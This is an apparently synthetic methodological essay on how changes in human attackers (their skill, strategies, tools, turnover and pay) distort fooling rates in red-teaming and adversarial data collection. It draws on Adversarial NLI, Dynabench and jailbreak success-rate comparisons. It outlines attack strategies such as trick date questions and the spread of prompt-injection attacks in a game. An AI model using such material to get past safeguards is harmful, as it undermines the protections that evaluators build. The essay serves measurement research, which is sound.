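# How changing attackers distort measurements of model robustness

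## Why a fooling rate measures attackers as well as models

In adversarial testing with people, a developer recruits attackers to find out how an AI model fails. The attackers, who may be crowdworkers, hired experts or volunteers, are asked to make the model do something wrong, such as misread a sentence, miss hate speech or give instructions for a crime. An attack counts as a break when it works and someone else confirms that the failure is real. Many developers then train the model on the breaks and have attackers test the new version. Each pass is called a round, and the version under attack is that round's target model. The fooling rate, also known as the model error rate or the attack success rate, is the share of attacks that end in a break.

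The fooling rate depends on both the model and its attackers, and both change between rounds. Developers usually read a fall in the rate as a sign that the model has become harder to break, but a change in the attackers can also lower it.

### The loop and its score

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) applied the loop to natural language inference, in which a model reads a passage and a second sentence and decides whether the passage supports the sentence, contradicts it or does neither. Workers received a passage and a target answer, and wrote a sentence meant to make the model answer wrongly. They could see the probability the model gave to each answer, so they could adjust a failed attempt and try again. Two other people checked each apparent success, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers held out some of the confirmed successes as a test set, trained a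 new model on the rest of the collected data, and repeated the process with that stronger model.

In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) turned this procedure into a public platform. They argued that fixed tests stopped being useful too quickly. GLUE, a well-known collection of language tasks, saturated within a year of its release, while models with excellent scores still failed on simple examples. People can look for whatever the newest model gets wrong, so a test that relies on them should stay useful for longer. It also produces a score, which Kiela and colleagues called "a concrete metric" for the field, since stronger models should make fewer errors when people attack them. They reported this score as the validated model error rate, which is the number of errors that other people confirmed divided by the number of examples submitted.

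The fooling rate probably caught on because it needs no separate test set, concerns the worst case rather than the average one, and tends to go down when training goes well.

Both papers attached conditions to the fooling rate. Nie and colleagues wrote that a lower error rate means a better model "assuming constant annotator quality and context-difficulty". Kiela and colleagues expected expert linguists to fool models much more often than crowdworkers did, which implies that one model can have two quite different error rates. These conditions are easy to lose because a percentage alone doesn't show who tried to fool the model.

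### Skill minus resistance

A formula from educational testing helps to show what goes wrong. In the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, a student's chance of answering a question correctly depends on the student's ability minus the question's difficulty. Put the attacker in the student's place and the target model in the question's, and it becomes:

log-odds of a break = attacker skill − model resistance

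The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. They are zero when the attacker's skill equals the model's resistance, and the attack then works half the time. At log-odds of −0.85 it works about 30% of the time, and at −1.65 about 16%. The zero point of the skill and resistance scale is a convention, because adding one to every attacker's skill and every model's resistance would not change the predictions.

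Researchers use the same formula on current AI systems. *CWE-bench* (2026), a set of security tasks for AI agents, includes a Rasch analysis of 250 tasks. On the same task of median difficulty, the predicted chance of success is 77% for the strongest tier of agents, 61% for the middle tier and 42% for the weakest. The analysis could place agents and tasks on one scale because every agent attempted every task, four times each.

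An ordinary sequence of attack rounds has no such overlap. One pool of attackers meets one model, and some weeks later a somewhat different pool meets the next model. The first round yields an estimate of skill minus resistance at that time, the second yields the same for the later date, and subtracting one from the other gives:

change in log-odds = change in skill − change in resistance

That is one observed quantity and two unknowns. A third round adds another observation and two more unknowns. Collecting ten times as many attacks in each round would make the estimate of the difference more precise, but it would not show how much each unknown contributes to that difference.

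In an invented example, a model has a resistance of 0.85 and the attackers have a mean skill of 0. If every attacker is treated as average for simplicity, the log-odds of fooling the model are −0.85 and the fooling rate is 30%. The developer then retrains the model, raising its resistance to 1.65, while weeks of practice raise the attackers' mean skill to 0.8. The log-odds are still −0.85, so the fooling rate is still 30%. Comparing the two rates would suggest that the retraining had achieved nothing, but attackers with their original skill would have fooled the new model only 16% of the time.

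In the second example, the model's robustness does not change. Veterans break the model on 40% of their attempts and novices on 10%. In the first round, veterans make half of the attempts, so the overall rate is 25%. By the second round, many veterans have left and they make only a fifth of the attempts, so the rate is 16%. A developer whose retraining between rounds had no effect would still see the rate drop by nine percentage points. If the developer attributed that drop to the model, it would look like an improvement of 0.56 on the log-odds scale, which is 70% of the real improvement hidden in the first example. With 1,000 independent attempts in each round, the drop would be about five times its standard error, so it would pass any ordinary significance test.

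Attackers who return for the second round help separate attacker skill from model robustness only if their own skill hasn't changed. *Inverse Suitability* (2026), a study from outside AI, gives the formal requirement for separating riders' skill from the difficulty of the conditions they ride in. The two can be told apart when the record of who faced which conditions forms a connected network, with no cluster of riders and conditions cut off from the rest. (The demonstration uses synthetic data, but the requirement is mathematical.) Returning attackers can connect the two rounds in this way, but if a month of practice has changed their skill, the calculation has to treat them as new people, and they no longer connect the rounds.

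The formula is a simplification. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024) applies a fuller version to human-written adversarial questions, with an extra term for how sharply success depends on the gap between skill and difficulty. A single number for resistance also cannot describe a model that resists one kind of attack well and another badly. Richer formulas would fit better, but they would add unknowns and so require more overlap.

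### Five ways in which attackers change

Practice is the most obvious way attackers change, and it mostly pushes the fooling rate up. *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks* (2022) reports how often its researchers fooled the model when they acted as their own attackers on Dynabench. In sessions with a single annotator, the share of successful attempts rose from 0 to 0.44, then 0.50, then 0.61. The sample is tiny, and the rate in sessions with two annotators hovered around 0.6 with no clear trend, perhaps because the pairs kept changing. Attackers can also improve while the rate falls. In *Learning from the Worst* (2020), a hate-speech project, the models' error rate fell over the rounds while the annotators grew more skilled, so the fall may understate how much the models improved. But tricks learned against one version of a model may stop working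 once the developer has trained on them, and tired or bored attackers may do worse than fresh ones.

Changes in attackers' strategy can quickly raise or lower the fooling rate, because attackers copy one another's discoveries. *Tensor Trust* (2023) is an online game in which players write instructions to guard their own accounts and try to get past the instructions guarding other people's. Players can see the attacks made on their own accounts, so successful attacks spread from victim to victim until most active accounts have a defence against them. The game's records show distinct waves of this kind. The same game could therefore produce an alarming fooling rate while a wave is building and a reassuring one after it has passed. *What Victims Take Away* (2026), a later study, found that players selectively reused attacks the game had scored as successes. Near misses did not spread in the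 same way, even though most of them looked like successes to an independent reader. If that holds elsewhere, the feedback a developer shows to attackers will shape what attackers try in the next round.

Attackers also drift towards easy targets. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six exercises and found that crowds working under time limits concentrated on the risk areas where attacks succeeded easily. The fooling rate rises when attackers move into such an area and falls when they are told to avoid it, even though the model hasn't changed.

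The best evidence on how tools affect the fooling rate comes from a randomised comparison in *Models in the Loop* (Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues, 2021). Crowdworkers wrote reading-comprehension questions, and some had an assistant, itself a language model, that suggested questions they could accept, edit or reject. Across the study, the assistants raised the fooling rate more than fivefold. Because the researchers assigned workers to conditions at random and paid them equally, the tool explains the increase much better than differences between the workers do.

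In one part of the study, workers wrote ordinary questions without trying to fool the target model, and it failed on 0.63% of them. With an assistant that suggested questions the target handled badly, the failure rate rose to 4.02%. With an assistant that suggested its own most probable questions, the rate was 0.62%, but the median time per question fell from 57 seconds to about 38. So a tool can raise the share of attempts that succeed, or it can leave that share unchanged and increase the number of breaks per hour. A tool that made attacks very easy to write might even lower the fooling rate, by adding many weak attempts to the round, while the total number of breaks went up.

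Turnover among attackers drives the second invented example, and its effect on the fooling rate depends on who leaves. Some evidence comes from bug bounties, in which organisations pay outsiders to report security flaws. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, 2016) found that each researcher can expect to find only a limited number of bugs in any one programme, and that newly launched programmes draw researchers away from older ones. If people who attack AI models behave similarly, an ageing target will lose experienced attackers for reasons unrelated to its resistance, and its fooling rate will fall. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025) found hardly any movement between the programmes it compared, probably because they covered different software. Tricks for manipulating one chatbot seem more likely to work on another, so Maillart's pattern may be the better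 guide here, though only a tentative one. The 2025 study also reports that the vast majority of new researchers never find a product bug, so an influx of recruits could lower a success rate even if every veteran stayed. Turnover raises the fooling rate when the people who keep failing give up, since the remaining pool is then stronger than the original one.

Incentives change how hard people try, and a reward for breaks usually raises the fooling rate. Bartolo and colleagues studied workers who had no assistant but could see the target model's answers and earned a bonus for each confirmed break. These workers fooled the model on 1.86% of questions, about three times the rate for ordinary question-writing. Because they had both the bonus and access to the model's answers, the study does not show how much each contributed. Other payment schemes would lower the rate, such as a flat fee per attempt,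 which rewards speed, or a bonus only for new kinds of break, which sends attackers after harder targets. Incentives also affect the other four sources, since better pay may bring veterans back or persuade novices to practise.

### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that a reported success rate estimates a probability, which has no definite meaning until someone specifies a threat model. In their account, a threat model has three parts: a criterion for success, a distribution over attackers' goals, and the conditions of the attack, including its constraints and the attacker's resources and information.

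From this they derive two requirements that together are enough to make a comparison meaningful. Conceptual coherence means that the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing, and measurement validity means that each rate is a sound measurement of its own probability. They use the analogy of a drug trial, where nobody would accept a comparison of two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one, however many patients took part.

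The main examples are jailbreaks, techniques for getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse. One published comparison reported success rates of 89% for a new jailbreak and 31% for its rival. But the new jailbreak was counted as successful if at least one of 392 responses was harmful, while its rival had only one response. A prompt that works one time in a hundred has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. The effect also appears with far fewer tries. A human attacker who succeeds on 10% of independent tries has a 41% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries, and a 65% chance in ten.

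Chouldechova and colleagues deal mostly with automated attacks, but their framework also applies to human attackers. The attacker pool is one of the conditions, because its skill, experience, tools and incentives are resources and information in the sense they intend. The first round then estimates the chance that someone from the first pool breaks the first model, and the second round estimates the same chance for the second pool and the second model. A claim about the models requires probabilities that differ only in the model, but these also differ in the attacker pool.

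Running the second round exactly like the first does not guarantee a valid comparison either, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out. In their example, a benchmark leaks into a model's training data between two tests. With human attackers, the reverse can happen, because the attackers may learn about the model between rounds. The same advertisement, screening test and instructions may bring back people who have spent a month studying it.

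The second requirement matters too, because somebody has to decide which attacks succeeded. In one of the paper's illustrations, two systems each have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the expected measured rates are 60% and 46% because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on each system. Bartolo and colleagues had a similar problem with human checking. Their target model's error rate was far below the 8.8% that an earlier study had reported for an older model. They suggested that their model was more robust and that the examples were checked more strictly, but the effects of these two changes can't be separated using the published rates.

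The raw rate is still the right measure for a company that wants to know how often today's attackers get through, with whatever skill and tools they now have. The company's threat model is the current pool of attackers, whoever it contains. In the first invented example, 30% is then the correct answer in both rounds, and people who rely on the model are no safer than before. But it would be a mistake to take the flat rate as evidence that the model has not improved. An earlier workshop paper, *Red Teaming*, concluded that success rates generally should not be compared across time, settings or systems. That seems too sweeping as a practical rule, and the later formulation is more useful because it identifies what a study would have to hold fixed.

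Feffer and colleagues propose questions to answer for any such exercise, including who is on the team, what expertise and incentives they have, whether there is a time limit, and which automated tools they may use. A developer who recorded the answers in every round could see whether the pool of attackers had changed, but would need a study designed for the purpose to measure how much that change affected the fooling rate.

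### Four designs

A fixed-budget design gives every model the same amount of attacker effort, such as a set number of hours or attempts, but the attackers can still differ in skill.

In a fixed-population design, either the same people attack every model or one pool of attackers is randomly divided among the models, and all the attacks take place in the same period. Differences in attackers' skill then affect all the models equally, apart from chance variation and, when one person attacks several models, the effect of the order in which they attack them.

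Held-out attackers are people whose attacks the developer never used to train or tune the model under test. Testing with them guards against a different error, in which a model learns the habits of particular attackers and appears robust only because the same people keep attacking it.

An anchor model is an older version that the developer keeps unchanged and has people attack again in later rounds. Because the anchor stays the same, any change in its fooling rate beyond chance comes from the attackers or from the way the study is run. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, kept a frozen model under attack alongside one that they retrained. *CoER* (2026) applies the same logic to automated attackers that plant malicious instructions in the material an AI agent reads. Their success rate against one unchanged model rose from 38.80%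 to 65.65% over the course of their training, and the whole increase came from the attackers. The method assumes that new skill works about as well on the old model as on the new one, which may not be true if attackers have specialised. If the assumption holds, an anchor can reveal improvement that the fooling rate hides in a case like the first invented example. The practised attackers would have fooled the original model 49% of the time instead of 30%, but they fooled the retrained model only 30% of the time.

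## Question answering: how much attackers vary against a fixed model

In extractive question answering, a model reads a short passage and answers a question by selecting part of the text. Attackers try to write questions that a person could answer from the passage but the model gets wrong. Researchers have had many people attack the same fixed model, so their results are useful for seeing how much the fooling rate depends on who attacks, how they prepare and what tools they have.

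### Practice and preparation

In May 2022 the Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection (DADC) ran a contest on the Dynabench platform. Each team submitted 100 questions, an expert checked them, and the team with the highest validated error rate won (DADC Workshop, *The DADC Shared Task*, 2022). Teams could practise beforehand as much as they liked on the same model used in the official round.

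*Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks* describes an attempt by three contestants with postgraduate degrees in linguistics and language processing. They wrote 49 questions in solo sessions, 37 in pairs and 14 as a group of three. The fooling rate rose from 0 to 0.61 in the solo sessions, stayed near 0.6 for the pairs, and fell from 0.50 to 0.33 for the group of three.

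The solo curve rests on only 43 questions, 21 of which fooled the model, after the contestants left out six that they thought Dynabench had scored wrongly. One split that fits the published figures is 0 out of 4 in the first session, then 4 out of 9, 6 out of 12 and 11 out of 18. On that split, an attacker with a constant 49% chance of success would still fail on all four questions in the first session about 7% of the time. The rise from the second session to the fourth is 17 percentage points, with a standard error of about 20. A study would need roughly 140 questions in each of those two sessions to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size. The curve suggests that the attacker learned, but there are too few questions to estimate how much with any precision.

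The passages may also explain part of the rise. Dynabench drew them at random, and the contestants skipped any that looked hopeless without recording how many. Over the whole contest, they fooled the model on all four of their science questions but on only 8 of 23 about sports, so an unlucky run of sports passages could have lowered the success rate in an early session. But the contestants also learned tricks along the way. For example, they noticed that the model tended to give short answers, and began asking for the "full location" of a TV show's plot.

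Whether pairs do better than people working alone depends on how effort is measured. Pairs fooled the model on 59% of the questions that counted, compared with 49% for people working alone. But when everyone's time is added up, each success took about 26 minutes for one person, 46 for two and 74 for three. A developer paying by the hour would therefore get more successes for the same money from people working alone.

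Kovatchev, Chatterjee and colleagues (2022), who reported taking first place in the contest, describe a different approach in *longhorns at DADC 2022*. Their team of linguists and computer scientists listed possible lines of attack, tried them on small samples and used the best ones in their official entry. One passage said that a radio show had moved to one theatre in October 1934 and to another on June 13, 1936. The team asked where the show was on June 13, 1935, and the model matched the day and month but chose the wrong theatre. Only a few of the strategies regularly worked more than half the time, so success depended heavily on the choice of strategy.

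Kovatchev and colleagues reported a fooling rate of 62%. The three contestants above had 47 successes out of 100 by Dynabench's count and 55 by their own. Experts had not validated any of these totals when the papers were written. With 100 questions per team, the standard error of the difference between two teams is about 7 points, so the gap is roughly one to two standard errors, depending on which count is used. It may reflect better preparation, but chance could account for much of it.

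The 62% also reflects learning from outside the official round. The team ran some of its pilots before the contest began, so it had already had practice when it started its 100 questions. A team that did all its learning during the official round would show a rising rate and a lower average, even if it ended up equally skilled. To compare attackers, a study therefore needs to record their practice as well as their scored attempts.

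### Suggestions as a change of tools

The effect of tools is much easier to measure, because Bartolo and colleagues ran a randomised comparison of question-writing assistants. They tested twenty settings and collected 2,000 validated questions in each. Every setting that asked workers to fool a model used the same target, which was the leading question-answering model on Dynabench at the time.

The DADC contestants probably faced the same model as the unassisted crowdworkers, or a closely related one, since the organisers also chose the platform's best model and the contestants attributed it to the same research group. Yet the crowdworkers fooled their target on 1.86% of questions, while the contest teams reported success on about half of theirs. The contest teams could skip passages and rehearse. Kovatchev and colleagues spent five to ten minutes on each passage, while the crowdworkers spent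 a median of about one minute per question. The passages and the checking also differed, so the attackers may not explain the whole gap.

The assistants differed in their training data and in how they chose which questions to suggest. Some suggested their most probable questions, some suggested those that a question-answering model answered worst, and others suggested those that the model answered with least confidence. In six settings the assistant also suggested an answer to write a question about, so workers did not have to choose one. The table compares unassisted attackers with three groups whose assistants were trained on AdversarialQA, an earlier collection of questions that people wrote to fool models.

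| Help available to attackers | Median time per question | Fooling rate | Time per break |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5 seconds | 1.86% | 4,863 seconds |
| Questions that left the model least confident | 72.1 seconds | 5.20% | 1,776 seconds |
| Answers, plus the assistant's most probable questions | 38.5 seconds | 5.63% | 988 seconds |
| Answers, plus questions that the model answered worst | 44.2 seconds | 9.46% | 668 seconds |

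Attackers who got the low-confidence questions were 17% slower per question than people with no help, perhaps because the suggestions were complicated and took time to fix, but they needed less than half as much time per break. The most effective assistant in the table cut the time per break to about a seventh of the unassisted figure. An assistant trained on both ordinary and adversarial questions produced the highest fooling rate in the study, 9.53%, but its users spent longer on each question and so took slightly more time per break than users of the most effective assistant.

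These figures measure the effect of having an assistant available. Workers asked for fewer than one suggestion per question on average, so the effect might be larger for people who used it every time. The final datasets contain work from only 1,559 of the 1,931 participants, partly because the researchers removed workers whose questions were too often invalid. If some assistants led more people to write invalid questions, the remaining groups would be less comparable. That could shift the rates a little, but it seems unlikely to explain a fivefold difference.

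A developer who wants to hold tools constant between rounds also has to decide whether that means keeping the same software or the same suggestions. An assistant that tests its suggestions on the current target model will offer different questions after the developer retrains that model, even if the assistant's software is unchanged. A stored set of suggestions would stay constant but would probably become less useful as the model improved.

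### Averaging over questions or over people

An earlier paper from the same group, *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021), used random assignment to compare models instead of tools. The researchers tested whether machine-written questions could make a model harder to fool. Their software selected passages from Wikipedia, found likely answers, and wrote a question for each. It then used the answers of six question-answering models to remove or relabel doubtful examples.

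They tested four versions of the RoBERTa model. The first was trained only on SQuAD, a standard set of reading-comprehension questions, and the second on SQuAD and AdversarialQA together. The third was also trained on 314,811 synthetic questions about the SQuAD passages, and the fourth was trained on all of this plus 1.5 million synthetic questions about other Wikipedia passages.

Crowdworkers attacked these models without knowing which one they faced. The researchers assigned each worker to a model by hashing the worker's identifier, which made the assignment effectively random. Workers earned 20 cents per question and a 50-cent bonus for each confirmed break, and each could write at most 50 questions. An expert checked every apparent break. All the passages came from test sets that none of the models had seen in training.

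Random allocation makes this a fixed-population design, so a large difference in fooling rates is good evidence that the models differ. Each person attacked only one model, so nobody could use tricks learned on one model against another. However, chance differences between the groups remain. Having the same attackers try every model would allow each person's results to be compared across models.

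| Training data | Annotators | Questions | Error rate averaged over questions | Error rate averaged over annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 33 | 705 | 21.4% | 20.7% |
| SQuAD and AdversarialQA | 40 | 798 | 15.5% | 17.6% |
| Both, plus synthetic questions on SQuAD passages | 32 | 820 | 6.7% | 8.8% |
| Both, plus synthetic questions on SQuAD and other passages | 30 | 769 | 9.2% | 12.3% |

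The researchers averaged over questions by dividing the number of confirmed breaks by the number of questions. They averaged over annotators by calculating each annotator's fooling rate and taking the mean. The two averages differ when annotators who write many questions succeed more or less often than those who write few.

Suppose one attacker writes 50 questions and fools the model with 2 of them (4%), while another writes 5 and fools it with 1 (20%). The fooling rate is 5.5% averaged over questions (3 out of 55) and 12% averaged over attackers. If the second attacker later writes 50 questions too, at the same 20% rate, the average over attackers stays at 12%, but the average over questions rises from 5.5% to 12% even though neither the model nor anyone's skill has changed.

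The average over questions minus the average over attackers equals the covariance between the number of questions each person wrote and their success rate, divided by the mean number of questions per person. In three of the four groups the average over questions was lower, so annotators who wrote more questions must have succeeded less often than the others. The pay may have encouraged this. At a success rate of 8.8%, the expected bonus is about 4 cents per question, compared with 20 cents for writing one, so a worker could earn more by writing quickly than by thinking hard. For the model trained only on SQuAD, the covariance was slightly positive.

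The main finding hardly depends on whether errors are averaged over questions or over annotators. Adding synthetic questions about SQuAD passages lowered the error rate by 8.8 points on either average, from 15.5% to 6.7% over questions and from 17.6% to 8.8% over annotators. But the apparent benefit of adding AdversarialQA to SQuAD is 5.9 points over questions and only 3.1 over annotators, so a developer could roughly double the claimed improvement by averaging over questions.

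The researchers proposed averaging over annotators to "eliminate annotator effect as a potential confounder", but this removes only the effect of some annotators writing more questions than others. A group that happened to contain better attackers would still have a higher average, though random assignment makes a large imbalance unlikely. Averaging over annotators also makes the result noisier, because someone who wrote five questions counts as much as someone who wrote fifty. It is better for estimating how a typical annotator in the pool would do, while averaging over questions describes the attacks actually submitted.

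Because people rather than questions were randomly assigned, the effective sample size is closer to the 30 to 40 annotators per model than to the 700 or 800 questions. If every question were independent, the fall from 15.5% to 6.7% would be almost six times its standard error. The published rates have no margins of error, but if individual annotators' rates had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the fall from 17.6% to 8.8% would be about two and a half times its standard error, which is still reasonable evidence of a real improvement. Under the same assumption, the 3.5-point difference between the two models with synthetic training data would be smaller than its standard error, so the trial gives little reason to think that the extra 1.5 million questions did harm.

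On the log-odds scale, the drop in the fooling rate from 17.6% to 8.8% with the better model is about 0.8. The difference between unassisted attackers and the best-equipped ones in Bartolo and colleagues' study is about 1.7, roughly twice as large. If a developer had introduced both the better model and the assistant between two rounds, and the assistant worked equally well against these models, the fooling rate would have risen from 17.6% to about 35% even though the model had become much more robust.

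The trial did not equalise the time annotators spent per question. They took an average of 95.9 seconds against the model trained on SQuAD and AdversarialQA, and 112.6 seconds against the one also trained on synthetic questions about SQuAD passages, possibly because they tried harder when their attacks kept failing. Confirmed breaks per hour of work fell from about 5.8 to 2.1, a drop of 63%. The fooling rate fell less, by 57% when averaged over questions and by 50% when averaged over annotators, so both averages somewhat understate how much more work it took to fool the improved model.

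## Adversarial NLI: changing strategies and a test set from unseen annotators

In the synthetic-data trial, attackers from one pool faced all four models under the same rules. In Adversarial NLI, attackers faced each target model in a separate round, so anything else that changed between rounds could also affect the fooling rate. Details published by Nie and colleagues show that several other things did change.

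One passage in this natural language inference task described *Toolbox Murders*, a 2004 horror remake of a 1978 film of the same name. An attacker wrote, "Toolbox Murders is both 41 years old and 15 years old." In 2019 this was true of the two films taken together, but the target model answered that the passage contradicted the statement.

### Three rounds and their scores

In round 1, the target was BERT-Large, a language model trained on SNLI and MNLI, two large collections of ordinary inference examples. For round 2, the researchers switched to RoBERTa, a stronger model, and added the round 1 data and FEVER, a set of claims paired with evidence, to the training data. They trained several copies from different random starting points and picked one at random for each attempt, so that attackers could not exploit the quirks of a single copy. The round 3 target was another group of RoBERTa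 models, also trained on the round 2 data.

All passages in rounds 1 and 2 came from Wikipedia. In round 3, the researchers added news, fiction, how-to instructions, transcripts of court proceedings and presidential debates, and passages from an older inference test.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3, all texts | Round 3, Wikipedia only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate before checking | 29.68% | 16.59% | 17.47% | 14.79% |
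| Error rate after checking | 18.33% | 8.07% | 8.60% | 6.92% |
| Mean tries per confirmed break | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 7.4 |
| Mean time per confirmed break | 199 seconds | 355 seconds | 284 seconds | 337 seconds |

The confirmed rate more than halved between rounds 1 and 2. In round 3 it rose slightly overall but fell by about a seventh on Wikipedia passages. About a fifth of the round 3 examples used those passages, which implies a rate of roughly 9.0% on the new kinds of text. The new texts account for the whole rise, so someone who compared only the overall rates would wrongly conclude that the model had become slightly easier to fool.

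On the log-odds scale, the fall from round 1 to round 2 is about 0.94, and the fall on Wikipedia passages from round 2 to round 3 is about 0.17. A rise of 0.17 in attackers' skill would have hidden the second fall, and an equal drop in skill could have produced it without any change in the model. The best question-writing assistants in Bartolo and colleagues' study had an effect about ten times as large as the second fall.

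### What else changed between rounds

Nie and colleagues assumed that annotator quality and passage difficulty were constant. Passage difficulty clearly changed in round 3, and the separate Wikipedia figures partly correct for this. Annotator quality is harder to check, because they do not report how many people attacked in each round or how many of them returned. They do report changes in working conditions. Pay went up as the rounds became harder, which probably raised the fooling rate. The switch to a group of models lowered it, because an attacker might see probabilities from one copy of the model and then have the next attempt judged by another.

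The researchers also raised the limit on attempts per passage and target answer from five in round 1 to ten in later rounds. This can lower the fooling rate even if the model and the workers stay the same, because workers use the extra attempts only on passages where they have already failed. Suppose each attempt has a 30% chance of success on half the passages and a 2% chance on the other half. If workers keep trying until they succeed or reach the limit, 12.2% of all attempts succeed under a limit of five, but only 9.3% under a limit of ten.

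The new limit can't explain the whole fall after round 1, though. Doubling the limit at most doubles the number of attempts, and it doesn't reduce the number of breaks if people make their first five attempts as they did before. So the new limit could at most have halved the rate, from 18.33% to about 9.2%, but the rate fell to 8.07%. The limit's real effect was probably much smaller than this maximum, so the round 2 target was probably a good deal more robust than the round 1 target, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

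The evidence is weaker for round 3. Nie and colleagues wrote that tries and time per confirmed break both rose in later rounds, which they took as a sign of increasing difficulty. Both rose from round 1 to round 2, but on Wikipedia passages in round 3, attackers needed more tries than in round 2 and slightly less time. Dividing mean time by mean tries gives about 59 seconds per try in round 1, 56 in round 2 and 46 on the Wikipedia passages of round 3.

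Attackers had become faster. If this was because they had practised, the lower fooling rate may understate the model's improvement. If they were instead putting less care into each attempt, that explains some of the fall in the fooling rate. Measured by the time attackers spent, the round 3 model was no harder to fool on Wikipedia passages than its predecessor.

Checkers confirmed 62% of apparent breaks in round 1 and only 49% in round 2. The attackers' work could have got worse, but a more robust model would produce the same drop with unchanged attackers. As real breaks become rarer, attackers' mistakes make up a larger share of the cases in which they and the model disagree.

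When different models are scored on the same fixed set of attacks, changes in the attackers can't affect the comparison. Nie and colleagues did this with the round 1 test set, which contains only sentences that fooled BERT. A RoBERTa model trained on the same data as the round 2 target got 68.7% of them right, and one trained on the same data as the round 3 target got 71.2%. With 1,000 sentences, the 2.5-point difference is only slightly larger than its standard error of about two points. This suggests that any improvement was small, at least against old attacks.

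The comparison on the round 2 test set is unfair, although it seems to show a much larger improvement, from 19.3% to 44.3%. The researchers built the set from sentences that had fooled the round 2 target, so a model with that target's training was bound to do badly on it.

### Which kinds of reasoning fooled the models

Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, examined how the successful attacks worked. They used the development sets, 3,200 confirmed breaks that the original researchers had kept for tuning models. A linguist spent several hundred hours labelling them with the kinds of reasoning a person would need to reach the right answer, and one break could have several labels.

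| Reasoning needed | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3, all texts | Round 3, Wikipedia only (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, dates and ages | 40.8% | 38.5% | 20.3% | 40% |
| Basic inference, such as word meanings, negation and comparison | 31.4% | 41.2% | 50.2% | 42% |
| Working out who or what a phrase refers to | 24.5% | 29.4% | 27.5% | 33% |
| Wordplay, rearranged sentences and implied meanings | 29.5% | 29.1% | 25.6% | 26% |
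| Outside facts and plausibility | 58.4% | 62.7% | 63.9% | 73% |

The last column is calculated from two sets of published figures. Williams and colleagues reported the shares for all Wikipedia breaks combined, and subtracting the breaks from rounds 1 and 2 leaves the 200 from round 3.

The most striking change in round 3 is that the share of numerical breaks halved, almost entirely because of the new texts. On Wikipedia passages the share stayed at about 40%, but on the other texts it was about 16%, and on fiction only 3.5%. Wikipedia articles often open with dates, while stories usually contain few numbers for an attacker to use. Nie and colleagues, who had seen a similar drop in a smaller sample, thought the changing mix of reasoning types fitted the idea that training on earlier breaks had improved the models and so pushed attackers towards more creative attacks.

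In the 2022 version of their study, Williams and colleagues also pointed to the source texts, and suggested that numerical breaks might have fallen slightly between rounds 1 and 2 because the target model had learned from round 1. The fall is only 2.3 percentage points, about one standard error, so chance could easily explain it.

The share of basic inference grew by almost ten points between rounds 1 and 2, more than four times the standard error. Both rounds used Wikipedia passages, so the texts are unlikely to explain the rise, which leaves the models and the attackers. Perhaps RoBERTa was relatively weak at this kind of inference, or perhaps attackers tried it more often after finding that it worked. Williams and colleagues described annotators as exploring at first and then converging on whatever fooled the current target, which would involve both a weakness in the model and a change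 in the attackers' behavior.

The labels cover only successful attacks, so they can't show whether attackers tried a strategy more often or succeeded with it more often. If 100 attempts to confuse a model with negation produce ten successes, attackers could get twenty by making twice as many attempts or by succeeding twice as often. Either change would have the same effect on the table. The training sets also contain failed attempts, so a researcher could label a sample of those and estimate how often attackers tried each strategy and how often it worked.

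A category's share of breaks can also rise without the model getting worse at it. If the development sets are representative of all confirmed breaks, basic inference fell from about 5.8 breaks per 100 submitted sentences in round 1 to 3.3 in round 2, and numerical reasoning fell from 7.5 to 3.1. Basic inference made up a larger share of a smaller total.

On Wikipedia passages, the share of breaks that needed outside facts or judgements of plausibility rose by about ten percentage points between rounds 2 and 3. The rise is about three standard errors, so attackers may have found a new kind of attack, or the model may have improved more in other areas. But the labels for this type are not very reliable. When a second expert relabelled a sample, the two experts agreed on only 61% of examples for this type, compared with about 86% for numerical reasoning.

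### Testing on people the model has never learned from

Crowdworkers have writing habits that a model can learn. Suppose one worker tends to use "only" when asked for a sentence that contradicts the passage. A model trained on that worker's sentences could learn to answer "contradiction" whenever the word appears, without comparing the sentence with the passage. It would then do well on new sentences by that worker and badly on sentences by other people.

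To guard against this, Nie and colleagues designated some annotators as "exclusive" and kept all of these annotators' work out of the training data. The test sets contain confirmed breaks by both exclusive annotators and others. Nie and colleagues reported each model's accuracy on the full test set of 3,200 examples and on the exclusive annotators' part, which they called ANLI-E. The table gives the results for RoBERTa as they added data from more rounds to its training.

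| Training data | Full test set | ANLI-E |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inference data and FEVER | 32.8% | 33.7% |
| The same, plus round 1 | 35.8% | 36.8% |
| The same, plus rounds 1 and 2 | 43.7% | 41.4% |
| The same, plus all three rounds | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Nie and colleagues called the differences negligible and concluded that their models did not rely too much on annotators' writing styles. "Negligible" is a fair description of the first two rows. But with all three rounds in the training data, RoBERTa scored 4.0 points lower on ANLI-E, and BERT and XLNet, another language model, scored 3 to 5 points lower.

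The model in the first row had not trained on text by any of the Adversarial NLI annotators. It did slightly better on the exclusive annotators' sentences, so those sentences were probably no harder in themselves. The gap appeared only after the model had trained on a lot of text by the other annotators, which is consistent with it having picked up some of their habits. Training on all three rounds raised accuracy by 20.9 points on the full test set and by 16.0 on ANLI-E, so about three quarters of the gain carried over to unseen writers.

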